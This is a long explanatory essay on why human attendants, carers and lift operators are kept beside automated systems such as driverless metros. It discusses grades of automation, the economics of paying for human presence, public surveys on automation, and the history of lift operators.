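# People kept beside automated systems for reassurance, care and accountability

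## What is a person beside a machine for, if not to control it?

Accompanying staff work beside an automated system mainly to calm users, give them physical help, keep them company or answer for what happens, rather than to operate, supervise or correct the system. Some metro trains, for example, carry an attendant even though they can start, stop, open their doors and brake for an obstacle with no staff aboard. Nursing homes that use robots and sensors still employ people who sit with residents, and shops with self-service tills still keep someone on the floor.

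Whether such posts will last, and whether they should, depends on what the person is there to do. Metros are a good first example because rail engineers have written down exactly which tasks belong to the machine, and because automated lines are now common. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistics brief from the international public transport association, counts sixty cities with at least one fully automated line at the end of 2023, up from thirteen in 2000. Those lines covered 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network.

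### Trains that can run empty

Railways describe automation on a scale called the Grades of Automation (GoA), which runs from 0 to 4. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, reproduces the scale from the international standard, task by task. In short form it looks like this:

| Grade | Name | What the system does | What staff still do |
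|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight | Controls the points | Everything else, including keeping clear of the train ahead |
| 1 | Non-automated | Sets a safe route, keeps trains apart, partly supervises speed | Drive, watch the track, work the doors |
| 2 | Semi-automated | Also keeps the speed safe, and may accelerate and brake | Take responsibility for the driving, watch the track, work the doors |
| 3 | Driverless | Drives and prevents collisions | Put trains into service, check their condition, handle emergencies, sometimes work the doors |
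| 4 | Unattended | All of this, doors included | Help with emergencies from a control centre |

Every entry concerns running the train, and the standard's definitions leave no place for staff who are aboard for any other purpose. But some metros with GoA4 lines put attendants on all trains for other reasons, such as customer service. Researchers at the Railway and Transport Strategy Centre at Imperial College London reported this in 2015, in work for the Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance. They called the arrangement "attended GoA4".

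UITP describes GoA4, the top grade of train automation, as running without any "operating staff" aboard, which allows for staff who do something else. China's Ministry of Transport, in its trial code for fully automatic urban rail, *城市轨道交通全自动运行系统运营技术和管理规范（试行）*, defines such a system as one that needs no crew intervention in normal conditions. A line could have a crew member on every train and still meet that definition.

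Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, analysed data from 23 lines and concluded that unattended operation could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. A metro that builds for GoA4 and then staffs every train gives up part of that saving. Its managers may think the attendants are worth the money, or somebody may have made it too difficult to remove them, and the existence of attended GoA4 lines doesn't show which.

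### Four roles, often in one uniform

A person beside a machine has a *control role* when they operate, supervise, override or correct it. For example, a shop assistant has a control role when they clear the error after a self-service till misreads the weight of some apples. Control roles serve as a contrast to everything else discussed here.

A person in the *reassurance role* is there to make users feel safe and willing to use the service. An attendant on a late-night train may only walk through the carriages between two stations, but some passengers board because the attendant is there.

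Someone in a *care role* gives a user physical help, attention or company. On the Docklands Light Railway (DLR) in east London, staff will help a passenger with impaired sight find a seat and will go with them as far as the gates of the next operator's station, according to Transport for London's *Access DLR* page.

The *accountability role* belongs to the identifiable person who must explain what the system did, put it right or bear the consequences. One example is a shop manager who hears that the till charged a customer twice and who has the authority to refund the money.

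Real jobs rarely fit just one of these definitions. Every DLR train has a Passenger Service Agent (KeolisAmey, 2025). The agents close the doors, which is control. One of them, Mike Warwicker, told FitzGerald (2019) that agents also drive the trains to and from the depot and run them by hand when they break down. KeolisAmey Docklands' job advertisement *Passenger Service Agent* lists passengers' "wellbeing and comfort" alongside running the train to schedule. Agents also check tickets, and the RMT union objects that the company imposed a target of 600 ticket "reads" a week without consultation (RMT London Calling, *Docklands Light Railway*). Ticket checking protects the railway's income, so it doesn't fit any of the four roles very well.

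Whether the DLR needs its agents therefore depends on which of their jobs is meant. As the railway now runs, it needs somebody to close the doors, but it may or may not need somebody to comfort people.

A post can also change type while the person in it does much the same work. The Office of Rail and Road places the DLR at GoA3 but notes that the system could technically run at GoA4. If the operator automated the doors, the agents would lose their most regular control task, and the line would be close to attended GoA4 with the same agents still aboard.

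New lines go through something similar. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* summarises a 2016 study of good practice, done when fifteen member metros were planning or running automated lines. After the testing period, metros may put staff aboard to respond quickly if the service proves unstable and to assist passengers. Once the line settles down, there should be less instability, and the job is then mostly assisting passengers. Staff in the control centre deal with incidents remotely. When Sydney's driverless metro opened its city stations in 2024, the state announced extra staff on trains and platforms for the "coming days and weeks", while commuters got used to the service. The announcement, NSW Government's *Historic day for Sydney as Metro comes alive under the city*, also mentions audio and video help points that connect passengers to the control centre. These provide remote presence,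 meaning a human whom users can reach by voice or video but who is not on the spot.

### Nine reasons for putting a human in an automated process

Lawyers have found the same confusion in automated decisions about benefits, prison sentences and medical treatment. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that policymakers often require a human in these decisions but rarely say what the human should do. They list nine possible reasons for including one. They do not sort the reasons by whether they concern control, but their descriptions make this fairly easy, and the last column below is an attempt to do so.

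| Reason | What the person is there to do | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and fit the output to the individual case | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop everything, when the system breaks down | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision acceptable | No |
| Dignitary | Show respect to people who would otherwise face a machine's verdict alone | No |
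| Accountability | Carry the legal or moral responsibility | No |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Connect users to the system | Partly |

Friction counts as control because the person slows the machine by having to approve what it does, as when a regulator makes a human sign off each high-speed financial trade. The justificatory role does not count, because the person must understand the decision but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, needs no power to change it. Interface work counts only when the person operates the machine, as a tax adviser does when typing a client's figures into a program, and not when a doctor tells a patient what an algorithm has diagnosed.

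Accountability is the difficult case. The role can exist without control, because an organisation can hold an employee responsible for an outcome they have no power over, but this may be unfair. Such an employee may be only a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence.

People who ask for a human in the process usually have the corrective role in mind, and it can do a lot of good. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. A later audit found an error rate of 93% when the system worked alone and 44% with a human reviewer, which is much lower but still unacceptable.

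The list covers only people who take part in a particular decision, and a metro attendant may take part in none. None of its nine rows describes someone who lifts a resident out of bed or sits and talks with her. Reassurance appears only in a remark that users may find a result easier to accept when they believe a human was involved, even if they are mistaken. An account of the care role therefore has to come from the study of services rather than of decisions.

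The warning about disguised reasons does carry over. People who want to protect a job have a strong incentive to present it as a safeguard against error, and Crootof and colleagues say that professionals often do. Their example is a human at the wheel of an automated truck, who might be there to correct the software, because a union insisted, or to absorb the liability after a crash. An observer couldn't tell which. If everybody talks only about errors, the obvious response is to demand a better machine, and the real reason for keeping the person there is never discussed.

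### The perfect-machine test

One way to identify what the person is for, apart from controlling the machine, is to imagine that the machine never failed at its task and ask what users would still lose if the person left.

Any staff work that would disappear if the machine did its task perfectly is control work, and better machines will reduce it. The work that would remain is the case for accompanying staff. What remains depends on how broadly the task is defined, so it is best to define it first, as what the operator bought the machine to do.

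A train driver's task is to move the train safely and work its doors, and a perfect automated system could do all of that. But the Office of Rail and Road points out that a driver's presence also deals indirectly with other things, including spotting track defects and severe weather, and responding to how people behave. Sensors might take over watching the track, but a train could run flawlessly and still leave a collapsed passenger without help. The regulator treats this loss as real but replaceable. It expects an unattended train to have a two-way voice link in every carriage and an evacuation plan at least as effective as having staff aboard. Passengers may be harder to satisfy. In a European survey of 519 people, reported in Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), acceptance was strong for GoA3 (driverless with staff aboard) and much lower for GoA4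 (unattended). Hardly any of the work that a perfect driving system would leave undone requires a person in the cab, but it is a reason to keep someone in the carriages.

The answer is different for a nursing-home carer. Even if a sensor never missed a fall and a hoist never hurt anyone, a resident without a carer would lose the person who noticed that she had stopped eating, did up her buttons and asked about her grandson. Most of the job lies outside the task of any one device. This thought experiment works well for tasks with a checkable result, such as detecting a fall. For a robot sold as a companion, supposing that it never fails assumes that a machine can provide company, which is the point in dispute, so the argument has to be about whether a machine can do that task at all.

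The case for a cashier is the weakest of the three. If the till scanned every item correctly and took every payment, many shoppers would miss at most a few friendly words. Some would miss more, such as a customer who needs help with a heavy bag or whose only conversation of the day is at the till. The shop might lose a deterrent to theft, but that doesn't count here because the question concerns users. Ticket checks on the DLR don't count for the same reason.

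People can be afraid of a machine that never fails if they don't yet know that it never fails, so the need for reassurance should be measured among users who have had time to get used to it. Unease that is gone after a month justifies a month of extra staff, roughly what Sydney announced, while unease that lasts for years would be a reason to keep someone permanently. Accountability also remains a partial reason to keep a person there, because a system that makes no mistakes can still apply an unjust rule. The person treated unjustly then wants reasons, and somebody with the power to make an exception.

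A post that fails the test is needed only because the machine has faults, and it will probably shrink as those faults do. That is no reason to dismiss anyone today, because machines still fail, and Michigan's claimants were better off with a reviewer than without one.

### Whether a post persists and whether it should

Whether this role persists is a question of fact about what customers pay for, what the law requires and what unions can win. Deciding whether it should persist means judging whether the person does enough good to justify the cost. It is easy to confuse the two questions, usually by treating a job's survival as evidence that people need it.

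In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the US rail safety regulator, issued a rule that generally required a second crew member on trains, whatever that person contributed. The agency's argument was about control. It described a kind of accident that is more likely with one person aboard if the locomotive has no device to stop it when the engineer becomes unresponsive, and it was willing to act even though no such accident had yet happened. Under the perfect-machine test, this reason disappears once the locomotive has such a device. The Association of American Railroads, which lobbies for the companies, replied that no evidence linked crew size to safety and that railroads and unions should settle staffing by collective bargaining. But the result of bargaining would reflect the relative strength of the two sides, and people who live beside the track take no part in it.

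The warm-body role is harder to judge because it fails the test completely but may still have some merit. Its benefit goes to the worker. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, argues that societies should deliberately keep meaningful work for humans, for the sake of people's self-worth and the communities they help to govern. One can accept that and still want the argument made openly, so that passengers, patients or taxpayers know what they are paying for.

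An operator can also make the opposite mistake and remove someone who is still needed. An attendant who helps a blind passenger off a train easily passes the perfect-machine test, but a metro that could cut its staff by 30% or more may still remove that attendant.

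## Why would anyone pay for a person whose task a machine can do?

A business that looks only at its accounts will keep someone beside a machine if that person brings in or saves more money than they cost. They bring money in when customers pay more, or come more often, because somebody is there. They save money by preventing losses such as vandalism or lawsuits. So a post survives in a market when

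*users per hour × what the average user will pay for the person's presence + losses prevented per hour > the hourly cost of employing the person*

Suppose an attendant costs $50 an hour and prevents no losses. If 400 train passengers an hour share the attendant, each has to be willing to pay 12.5 cents. In a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, there might be two trips an hour, and each passenger would have to be willing to pay $25. Here are those two cases with two more, all at $50 an hour and all invented for illustration:

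| Where the person works | Users per hour | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Busy train | 400 | $0.125 |
| Nearly empty late train | 20 | $2.50 |
| One robotaxi | 2 | $25 |
| Control room, on call for 100 robotaxis | 200 | $0.25 |

The 12.5 cents is an average. The total would be the same if one passenger in ten would pay $1.25 and the rest nothing, but the operator can't charge only the passengers who want an attendant. It would more likely recover the money through extra journeys. At a fare of $2.50, the attendant covers the wage by attracting 20 extra passengers an hour to a train that would run anyway.

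By this arithmetic, attended trains should be fairly common and attended robotaxis almost unknown, even if passengers are equally nervous in both. Robotaxi companies would offer remote presence instead, because one person on a video link can cover many cars. But a train operator that followed the arithmetic strictly would staff rush-hour trains and leave midnight trains unstaffed, which is probably the opposite of what nervous passengers want.

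Some users would even pay not to have a person there. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the economist Philip Trammell observes that many people already prefer a ride with Waymo, a robotaxi service, to one with a human Uber driver. He expects nearly everyone to share this preference in the long run, especially once a robot helps with the bags. That is a guess, but if he is right, the $25 isn't the main obstacle.

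The cost of reassurance can be spread across a whole carriage, since everyone in it can see the same uniform. Most care helps only one person at a time. An attendant walking a blind passenger to the lift is doing nothing for the other 399, and a nursing-home carer can't dress two residents at once. The cost per user of care is therefore closer to the robotaxi's than the train's, so either users must pay a great deal or somebody else must pay for them.

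### Cost disease and income effects

A Schubert quartet takes four players about as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen used the performing arts to show why such work becomes more expensive. When a factory worker's output per hour doubles, the factory can double the wage without spending more on each item. The quartet's output stays the same, but its members could take factory jobs, so the concert hall has to raise their pay too, and each concert costs more. This effect is called cost disease, and it affects any work in which people can't produce more per hour.

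Accompanying staff are especially prone to cost disease, in which labour costs rise because wages grow faster than productivity. If wages double while an attendant still looks after 400 passengers an hour, the cost per passenger rises from 12.5 cents to 25 cents, even as the automated part of the journey may be getting cheaper.

Passengers' incomes will usually have risen too, and richer passengers may pay more for company or help. The *income elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1%. Food has a low elasticity because people can eat only so much. Economists call a good with an elasticity above 1 a luxury, and it takes a growing share of spending as people get richer. Similarly, an attendant's post stays as viable as before if passengers' willingness to pay for it grows as fast as wages. If their willingness to pay grows half as fast,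 the post eventually disappears, even though each passenger would pay more for it than their grandparents would have.

### Imas and the relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks demand for human service will grow fast enough to support a large part of the economy. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), he argues that AI makes ordinary products cheap, which leaves people with more to spend, and that they spend much of it on things for which demand grows faster than income. Many of those things are valuable partly because a human provided them, so automating them would remove some of that value. They therefore stay expensive, and cost disease further raises their share of spending. Imas calls this part of the economy the *relational sector* and expects the lasting jobs to be there. He regards jobs monitoring AI systems, which are control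 roles, as transitional.

The historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today, although Americans eat more. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices, including cost disease, account for the rest. This is good evidence that people want different things as they get richer, but weaker evidence that they want other people to provide them, because the growing sector in these studies is services, which includes banking apps as well as hospice nursing.

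Imas also looks at what richer households buy now. In a 2022 US government survey, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth. The gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, all of which he considers relational. But entertainment spending can go on televisions as well as theatre tickets, and parents who pay for a degree may care more about the qualification than the lecturer. Starbucks went back to hiring baristas after trying more automation, which is more relevant evidence but comes from only one company.

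The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI had contributed to the print and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-made work. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, so a single copy doesn't feel unique. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which is a stronger claim than the essay's 21% supports.

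### Does exclusivity matter to a frightened passenger?

These percentages measure exclusivity, the extra value of having something that other people can't have. Imas's theory relies heavily on exclusivity. People can always want to be further ahead of their neighbours, so this kind of demand is hard to satisfy, and they can keep spending on it after they have enough food and furniture.

Demand for reassurance and for much of care may well level off, as demand for food does, and the art-print result gives no reason to think otherwise. A frightened passenger gains nothing from knowing that the next train has no attendant, and a care home resident who needs help getting dressed doesn't need it twice a morning because a nearby home is short of staff.

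Imas does include nurses, teachers and therapists in the relational sector, but for a different reason. He says their attention, memory and warmth are part of what people buy. This is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence for it because the bidders never met the artist.

The psychologist Claudia Civai and her colleagues came closer to answering this question in *Human Contact in the Digital Age as a Scarce Social Good*. They ran three online studies, with a total of 2,918 people, about services in education, finance, mental health and fitness. Participants consistently valued the version with a human more than the digital one, and framing human contact as scarce raised its value further. In an earlier version of the research, described by George Wigmore of City St George's, University of London, the researchers created this sense of scarcity by asking people to recall times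 when they had struggled for lack of human interaction. That reminded people of need, the motive that matters for care, rather than exclusivity. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and nobody had to pay.

Imas admitted to Patel that the data to settle the matter don't exist. He wants researchers to price individual tasks. For example, they could ask how much more a patient would pay for a medical service if a human doctor delivered the diagnosis and machines did everything else. The same method would work for a driverless train with an attendant.

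### Waiters, bar bands and cinema musicians

In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, looks to history for people who kept their jobs after a machine could do them. His main examples are waiters and musicians.

In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's gave 125 of its locations tablets that let diners order and pay at the table. Thousands of restaurants now have them, but the US still has 1.9 million waiters, and government forecasters expect the number to fall by only 1% over a decade. The job has survived in large part because tablets can't carry food, so Ozimek is wrong to say that it has been fully automated on paper. His better evidence is that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, and they also employ extra people to pull out chairs and advise on wine. Their customers could presumably pull out their own chairs,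 so some of them must be paying for the attention.

Musicians are a clearer example, because a recording does replace the whole sound. Player pianos and commercial phonographs both date from the 1890s, yet the US now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. A commenter on Ozimek's essay objected that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are now only a little over half as many musicians per person as there were then.

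The objection is serious because Americans also became far richer over that period. If live music were a luxury in the economist's sense and nothing else had changed, the number of musicians per head should have risen. Ozimek makes a weaker claim, that the human touch appears to be a "normal good", which people buy more of as their incomes rise. He concedes that empirical evidence is hard to find. People can buy more of a normal good every year and still spend a shrinking share of their income on it.

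He also mentions the musicians who accompanied silent films in cinemas. When sound arrived in 1927, the Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music", but the cinema jobs still disappeared. Bar bands survived, probably because people go to a bar partly for the band, whereas cinema audiences had come for the film. A train attendant is more like the cinema pianist in this respect, because passengers come for the journey. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the soundtrack replaced the pianist's playing, whereas a self-driving train doesn't replace the attendant's help when a passenger faints.

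### Trammell's reply

What changed for musicians was that people got other things to spend their money on, and this is Trammell's main objection to Imas. Trammell begins by making the case for human work as strong as he can. He supposes that a person's wellbeing depends on the quantity of machine-made goods, *K*, and of human services, *L*, in this way:

*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

These people don't care much about the human touch, since machine-made goods can contribute up to 10 and human services only up to 1. But robots can multiply *K* without limit, while human hours are limited. If *L* stays at 1 and prices follow the value of one more unit of each good, people spend about 12% of their money on human services when *K* is 2, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10. By then they have so much of everything else that another unit is nearly worthless to them.

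Trammell points out that the weakness in this argument is the fixed ceiling of 10. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same reasoning to predict that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend everything on singers. A thousand years later, spending on singers is still close to nothing, because people invented cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. If inventions raise the ceiling in step with *K*, the share of spending that goes to human services falls as *K* grows. In Trammell's version of the formula for this case, that share is 9% when *K* and the ceiling are both 10, and 1% when both are 100.

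He finds the same pattern in single markets. Original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under 20% today, although its maker could produce as much as it liked and no other company could sell it. Competitors kept inventing other drinks. On this view, being human is like a brand that people are fond of, and that fondness rarely stops them from trying new products.

Imas replies that industrial goods beat artisans' goods because most households were still too poor to turn down a cheap shirt, and that tastes change once cheap shirts are plentiful. He suggests looking at billionaires, who buy a lot of handmade things, to find out what people want when money is no constraint. Trammell answered in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have probably favoured human services since the Dark Ages. We are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we still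 spend roughly none of our income on human performers. Comparing rich and poor today shows what people choose from the goods and services available now, and that selection will change.

Trammell has the stronger argument about the long run. It also fits recent findings by the economist Joachim Hubmer, whom both men cite. Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of national income fell anyway because technology created new uses for capital. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it won't fall to zero, which is less than his critics sometimes suppose. Even that isn't certain, since he agreed in the conversation with Patel that it would go to zero if new machine-made goods arrived fast enough and the variety of human services didn't grow similarly.

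Neither outcome decides whether a metro keeps its attendants. Even if human work made up only a small share of the economy, a metro could keep them by collecting 12.5 cents from each passenger, though that figure may change. If automation pushed wages down, attendants would become cheaper to keep.

Trammell also argues that human services will lose out because they take up customers' time. People might refuse even a free concert if they could spend the evening on some astonishing machine-made entertainment instead. This threatens singers but hardly affects attendants, because a train journey takes the same time with or without an attendant aboard. Attendants are more threatened by inventions that meet the same need in another way, such as a help point that gets a quick answer, or a private driverless car in which the passenger never meets a stranger.

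### Objections that fade and objections that don't

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations for their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025), to find out which jobs the public would insist on keeping human even when machines do them better. Seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu, *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), describe the method. Each person read the official descriptions of ten occupations and said whether current AI should take over the core tasks. They then answered again while imagining that AI could outperform humans at a much lower cost. They also rated statements about whether using AI in the job would be wrong however well it performed, such as whether they would feel betrayed to discover it. Friis and Riley averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7. They classed a job as morally repugnant to automate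 if the 95% confidence interval around its mean score lay entirely above the midpoint of 4.

A majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with present AI, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. About 12% of occupations were off limits on moral grounds. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists the extremes, with clergy at 5.91, childcare workers at 5.86, and marriage and family therapists at 5.64, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

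Friis and Riley call an objection to automation *performance-based* if it would go away once the machine was good enough, and *principle-based* if it wouldn't. Answers about present AI don't separate the two, so an employer can't use them to tell how much resistance will fade as machines improve. With present AI, 70% of occupations lack majority support for automation. The survey's second scenario, in which machines are better and cheaper, is close to the perfect-machine test, with the public as judge. In that scenario the share falls to 42%, and most of those occupations don't meet the test for moral repugnance.

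The jobs people want to protect involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. By contrast, the public is ready for some jobs, including cashier work, to be automated before the technology can do them.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about accompanying staff. The questions covered each occupation's core tasks, so no one was asked whether an attendant should stay on a train once it drives itself. The 23,570 ratings cover 940 occupations, or about 25 each, which is enough to distinguish clergy from file clerks but not to rank similar jobs.

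People may give up even principled objections to a machine if it is much better or cheaper. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, doubts that people will always prefer a human doctor or judge, however capable the alternative becomes. He thinks a moral objection can last indefinitely only if it doesn't depend on results at all. Friis and Riley told people that the AI was better and cheaper, but not by how much. A parent who rejects a slightly better robot nanny may reconsider if one costs a tenth as much.

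### Saying and paying

Surveys record *stated preferences* (what people say they want), not *revealed preferences* (what they choose when they have to pay or travel). In an article that SUFE, a university in Shanghai, reposted as *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), Riley himself warns that the answers were hypothetical and that people may be less comfortable with automation once it happens. The survey also didn't ask people about their own jobs.

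They may also object less than they said they would. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. They told half of them that AI had written it and let the others believe the author was human. The participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how long they would spend on tedious typing, to read the ending. They then rated the story. The AI label lowered the ratings considerably, but the two groups had offered almost the same amount of time and money, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. This was true even of the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing.

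*Creative destruction* (2026), a study of an experimental market in video games, has a similar result. Consumers would pay more for games designed by AI than for games by human amateurs, even when told which were which.

But moral objections to AI sometimes affect behaviour. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports research by de Mello and colleagues in which one standard deviation more moralising about AI predicted 42% less use, even where AI would have benefited the person. So it would be wrong to dismiss the 12% as talk. Unlike refusing to use a chatbot, though, keeping a human beside a machine means someone has to pay a wage.

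Stories and games also reach the customer without their maker. A reader can enjoy a story without thinking about who wrote it, but someone who wants a hand to hold can't ignore whose hand it is. So these experiments are better evidence against a general premium for human-made things than against paying for human care. Repugnance can also work through the law instead of the market. Most countries forbid organ sales, for example, although there are willing buyers.

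### Who can afford a person

Better-off people say they would pay the most for human service. In Civai and colleagues' studies, people with higher incomes offered more for human contact but not for the digital alternatives. According to the business school IMD, almost 80% of affluent households surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 would rather pay at least half a percentage point extra for a human financial adviser than use an automated service. On savings of $1 million, that is at least $5,000 a year.

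Poorer people are more likely to get a machine instead of a person. The SBS essay *Human contact is now a luxury good* points out that any classroom, hospital or restaurant that can fit a screen can use one to cut costs. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* adds that poor people encounter AI where the consequences are most serious, such as when debt collectors use it to pursue them.

Economic growth alone won't make one-to-one service easier to afford, because each hour of it takes an hour of someone's work. If help costs $50 an hour, a person who earns $150 an hour can buy an hour of it with twenty minutes' work, while a person who earns $15 needs three hours and twenty minutes. If all wages double, the price of help doubles too, and both people must work as long as before to buy it. Help becomes easier for the lower earner to afford only if incomes become more equal or someone else pays part of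 the bill. Ozimek favours doing both, through redistribution and a wage subsidy. A subsidy of $10 an hour would cut the cost of the train attendant to 10 cents a passenger, but the person in the robotaxi would still cost $20 a trip.

When 400 people share an attendant, nearly everyone can afford the 12.5 cents each, so the attendant is not a luxury in this sense. But willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as on how much they need the help. A poor passenger who can't leave the train without assistance may be able to offer less than a rich one who just likes seeing a uniformed attendant. An operator that staffed its trains by willingness to pay alone would tend to put attendants on the lines that wealthy people use.

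## Do passengers need staff aboard to feel safe?

How much passengers will pay for reassurance depends partly on how long they stay afraid of the machine. Lifts provide the best evidence of how long that fear lasts, because people have ridden in automatic ones for more than a century. Operators kept working in busy buildings for about half that time, and then the job almost vanished.

### Why lift operators stayed so long

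*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn's report for American public radio, tells the popular version of the story. Engineers produced a driverless lift in 1900, but passengers saw nobody at the controls and walked straight out. Then in 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators brought the city to a halt, and building owners demanded a change. The industry won passengers over with advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons, and with a soothing recorded voice, a telephone and a big red stop button. Henn concludes that the public took more than fifty years to become comfortable, a delay that Google's designers hoped to avoid with their self-driving car.

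Lee Gray, the historian Henn interviewed, describes technical limits which suggest that fear wasn't the main cause of the delay. His series in the trade magazine Elevator World, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, explains that the first automatic lifts suited private houses and small blocks of flats. Passengers had to open and close the doors by hand when getting in and out. The car answered only one call at a time, and it had to travel slowly to stop level with the floor. An office tower with hundreds of people arriving at nine o'clock couldn't have relied on such a lift, even if its tenants had been willing to ride without an operator.

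In 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on "collective control", in which the lift stores several calls and picks up everyone going the same way. Otis offered one version without an operator and another in which the operator closed the doors before the car set off, so operators in busy buildings still had a role in controlling the lift. Some owners used a cheaper arrangement called dual control, with operators in the morning, noon and evening rush hours and automatic running in between. This suggests that these owners did not keep operators mainly to calm people, since a nervous passenger is most likely to ride alone in the quiet hours.

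Automatic lifts seem to have become practical for busy offices only around 1950. The Health Care Blog quotes Otis engineer Stephen Nichols, who dates the "first operatorless elevator" to that year, in a Dallas office building. Gray's account includes much older ones, so Nichols can't mean the first of any kind. Time's *GOODS & SERVICES* reported a similar claim from Otis about an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, where the new system cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators.

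From then on, fear did keep some operators in work. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, another of Gray's articles, quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* report on New York's new automatic lifts, which predicted that operators would go on running most of them until the owners thought tenants "brave enough to do their own button pushing". An automatic lift with an operator was the equivalent of an attended GoA4 metro train.

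Operators were probably kept on to reassure passengers for years rather than decades. Realtime1960s, a blog that retells the news of that decade, reports that the Empire State Building planned to replace 58 of its 74 lifts with automatic ones by the end of 1965. The building still employed 100 operators, but they ran older lifts that needed them. The managers expected to dismiss 65 of them and recover the $2 million cost within five years, which leaves little time for keeping anyone on to calm the tenants. It also implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year per operator. In 1927 an Otis representative had put the cost of four operators at about $4,000 a year, or $1,000 each. Prices overall had less than doubled since then, so the increase looks like cost disease, although the 1927 figure is for apartment houses and the later one is for a skyscraper.

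### What the strike changed

The 1945 strike is weaker evidence about fear than the popular story suggests. 32BJ SEIU, the union that called the strike, says in *Our History* that about 1.5 million people would neither cross the picket lines nor climb the stairs during the six days. They stayed away because office lifts couldn't run without an operator, and nobody had offered them automatic ones. On the fifth day, the owners and strikers accepted arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *LIFT WORKERS’ STRIKE* (1945). The union got a ten-year peace agreement.

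The strike showed owners how much a few thousand strikers could cost them, which may well have made automation more attractive. But it didn't make passengers any less nervous, and wages alone would have been a good reason to automate once the technology was ready.

Several things took over the operator's job of reassuring passengers. The stop button gave them some control, and in some lifts pressing it let them speak to an engineer through a loudspeaker, an early form of remote presence. A recorded voice told people what to do and, if something went wrong, to "be calm". *The New Yorker* expected owners to switch the voices off once tenants had learned to manage, and after that passengers were used to the lifts and needed no other reassurance.

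Habit did less to ease the fear of other passengers. In 1953 a Chicago union with 4,000 operators and starters was campaigning against automatic lifts, according to a news report reproduced by Pessimists Archive. Its president told tenants that operators protected them, and he mentioned assaults. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some owners took the problem seriously. In New York in the 1960s, doormen watched the inside of automatic lifts on screens in the lobby. One told a reporter that he had spotted a stranger on the screen, gone after him and thrown him out. His building no longer had a lift operator, but a doorman it already employed was still watching the passengers.

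A few expensive buildings still have elevator operators. Design Observer describes a building in New York's Chelsea district where the operators make sure that young women who come home drunk reach the right floor and apartment.

### What Europeans said in 2025

Trains that run themselves are still unfamiliar to many people, particularly outside metros. Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues, in *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, give the full results of the passenger survey that Europe's Rail summarised. Between May and September 2025, 519 people in 23 countries filled in an online questionnaire. After reading a description of each Grade of Automation, they chose the one they would prefer:

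| Grade | Who is aboard | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, who drives | 10% |
| GoA2 | A driver, with the system controlling speed | 36% |
| GoA3 | Staff but no driver | 47% |
| GoA4 | Nobody, unless the operator chooses | 7% |

So the most popular choice was to give up the driver but keep somebody on the train. Respondents could name only one favourite, so the 7% leaves out anyone who preferred GoA3 but may also be quite willing to board a GoA4 train. Other answers suggest that many would. Asked whether they would feel safe on an unattended train, respondents averaged 3.23 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 53% had no preference between a train driven by a human and one that drove itself.

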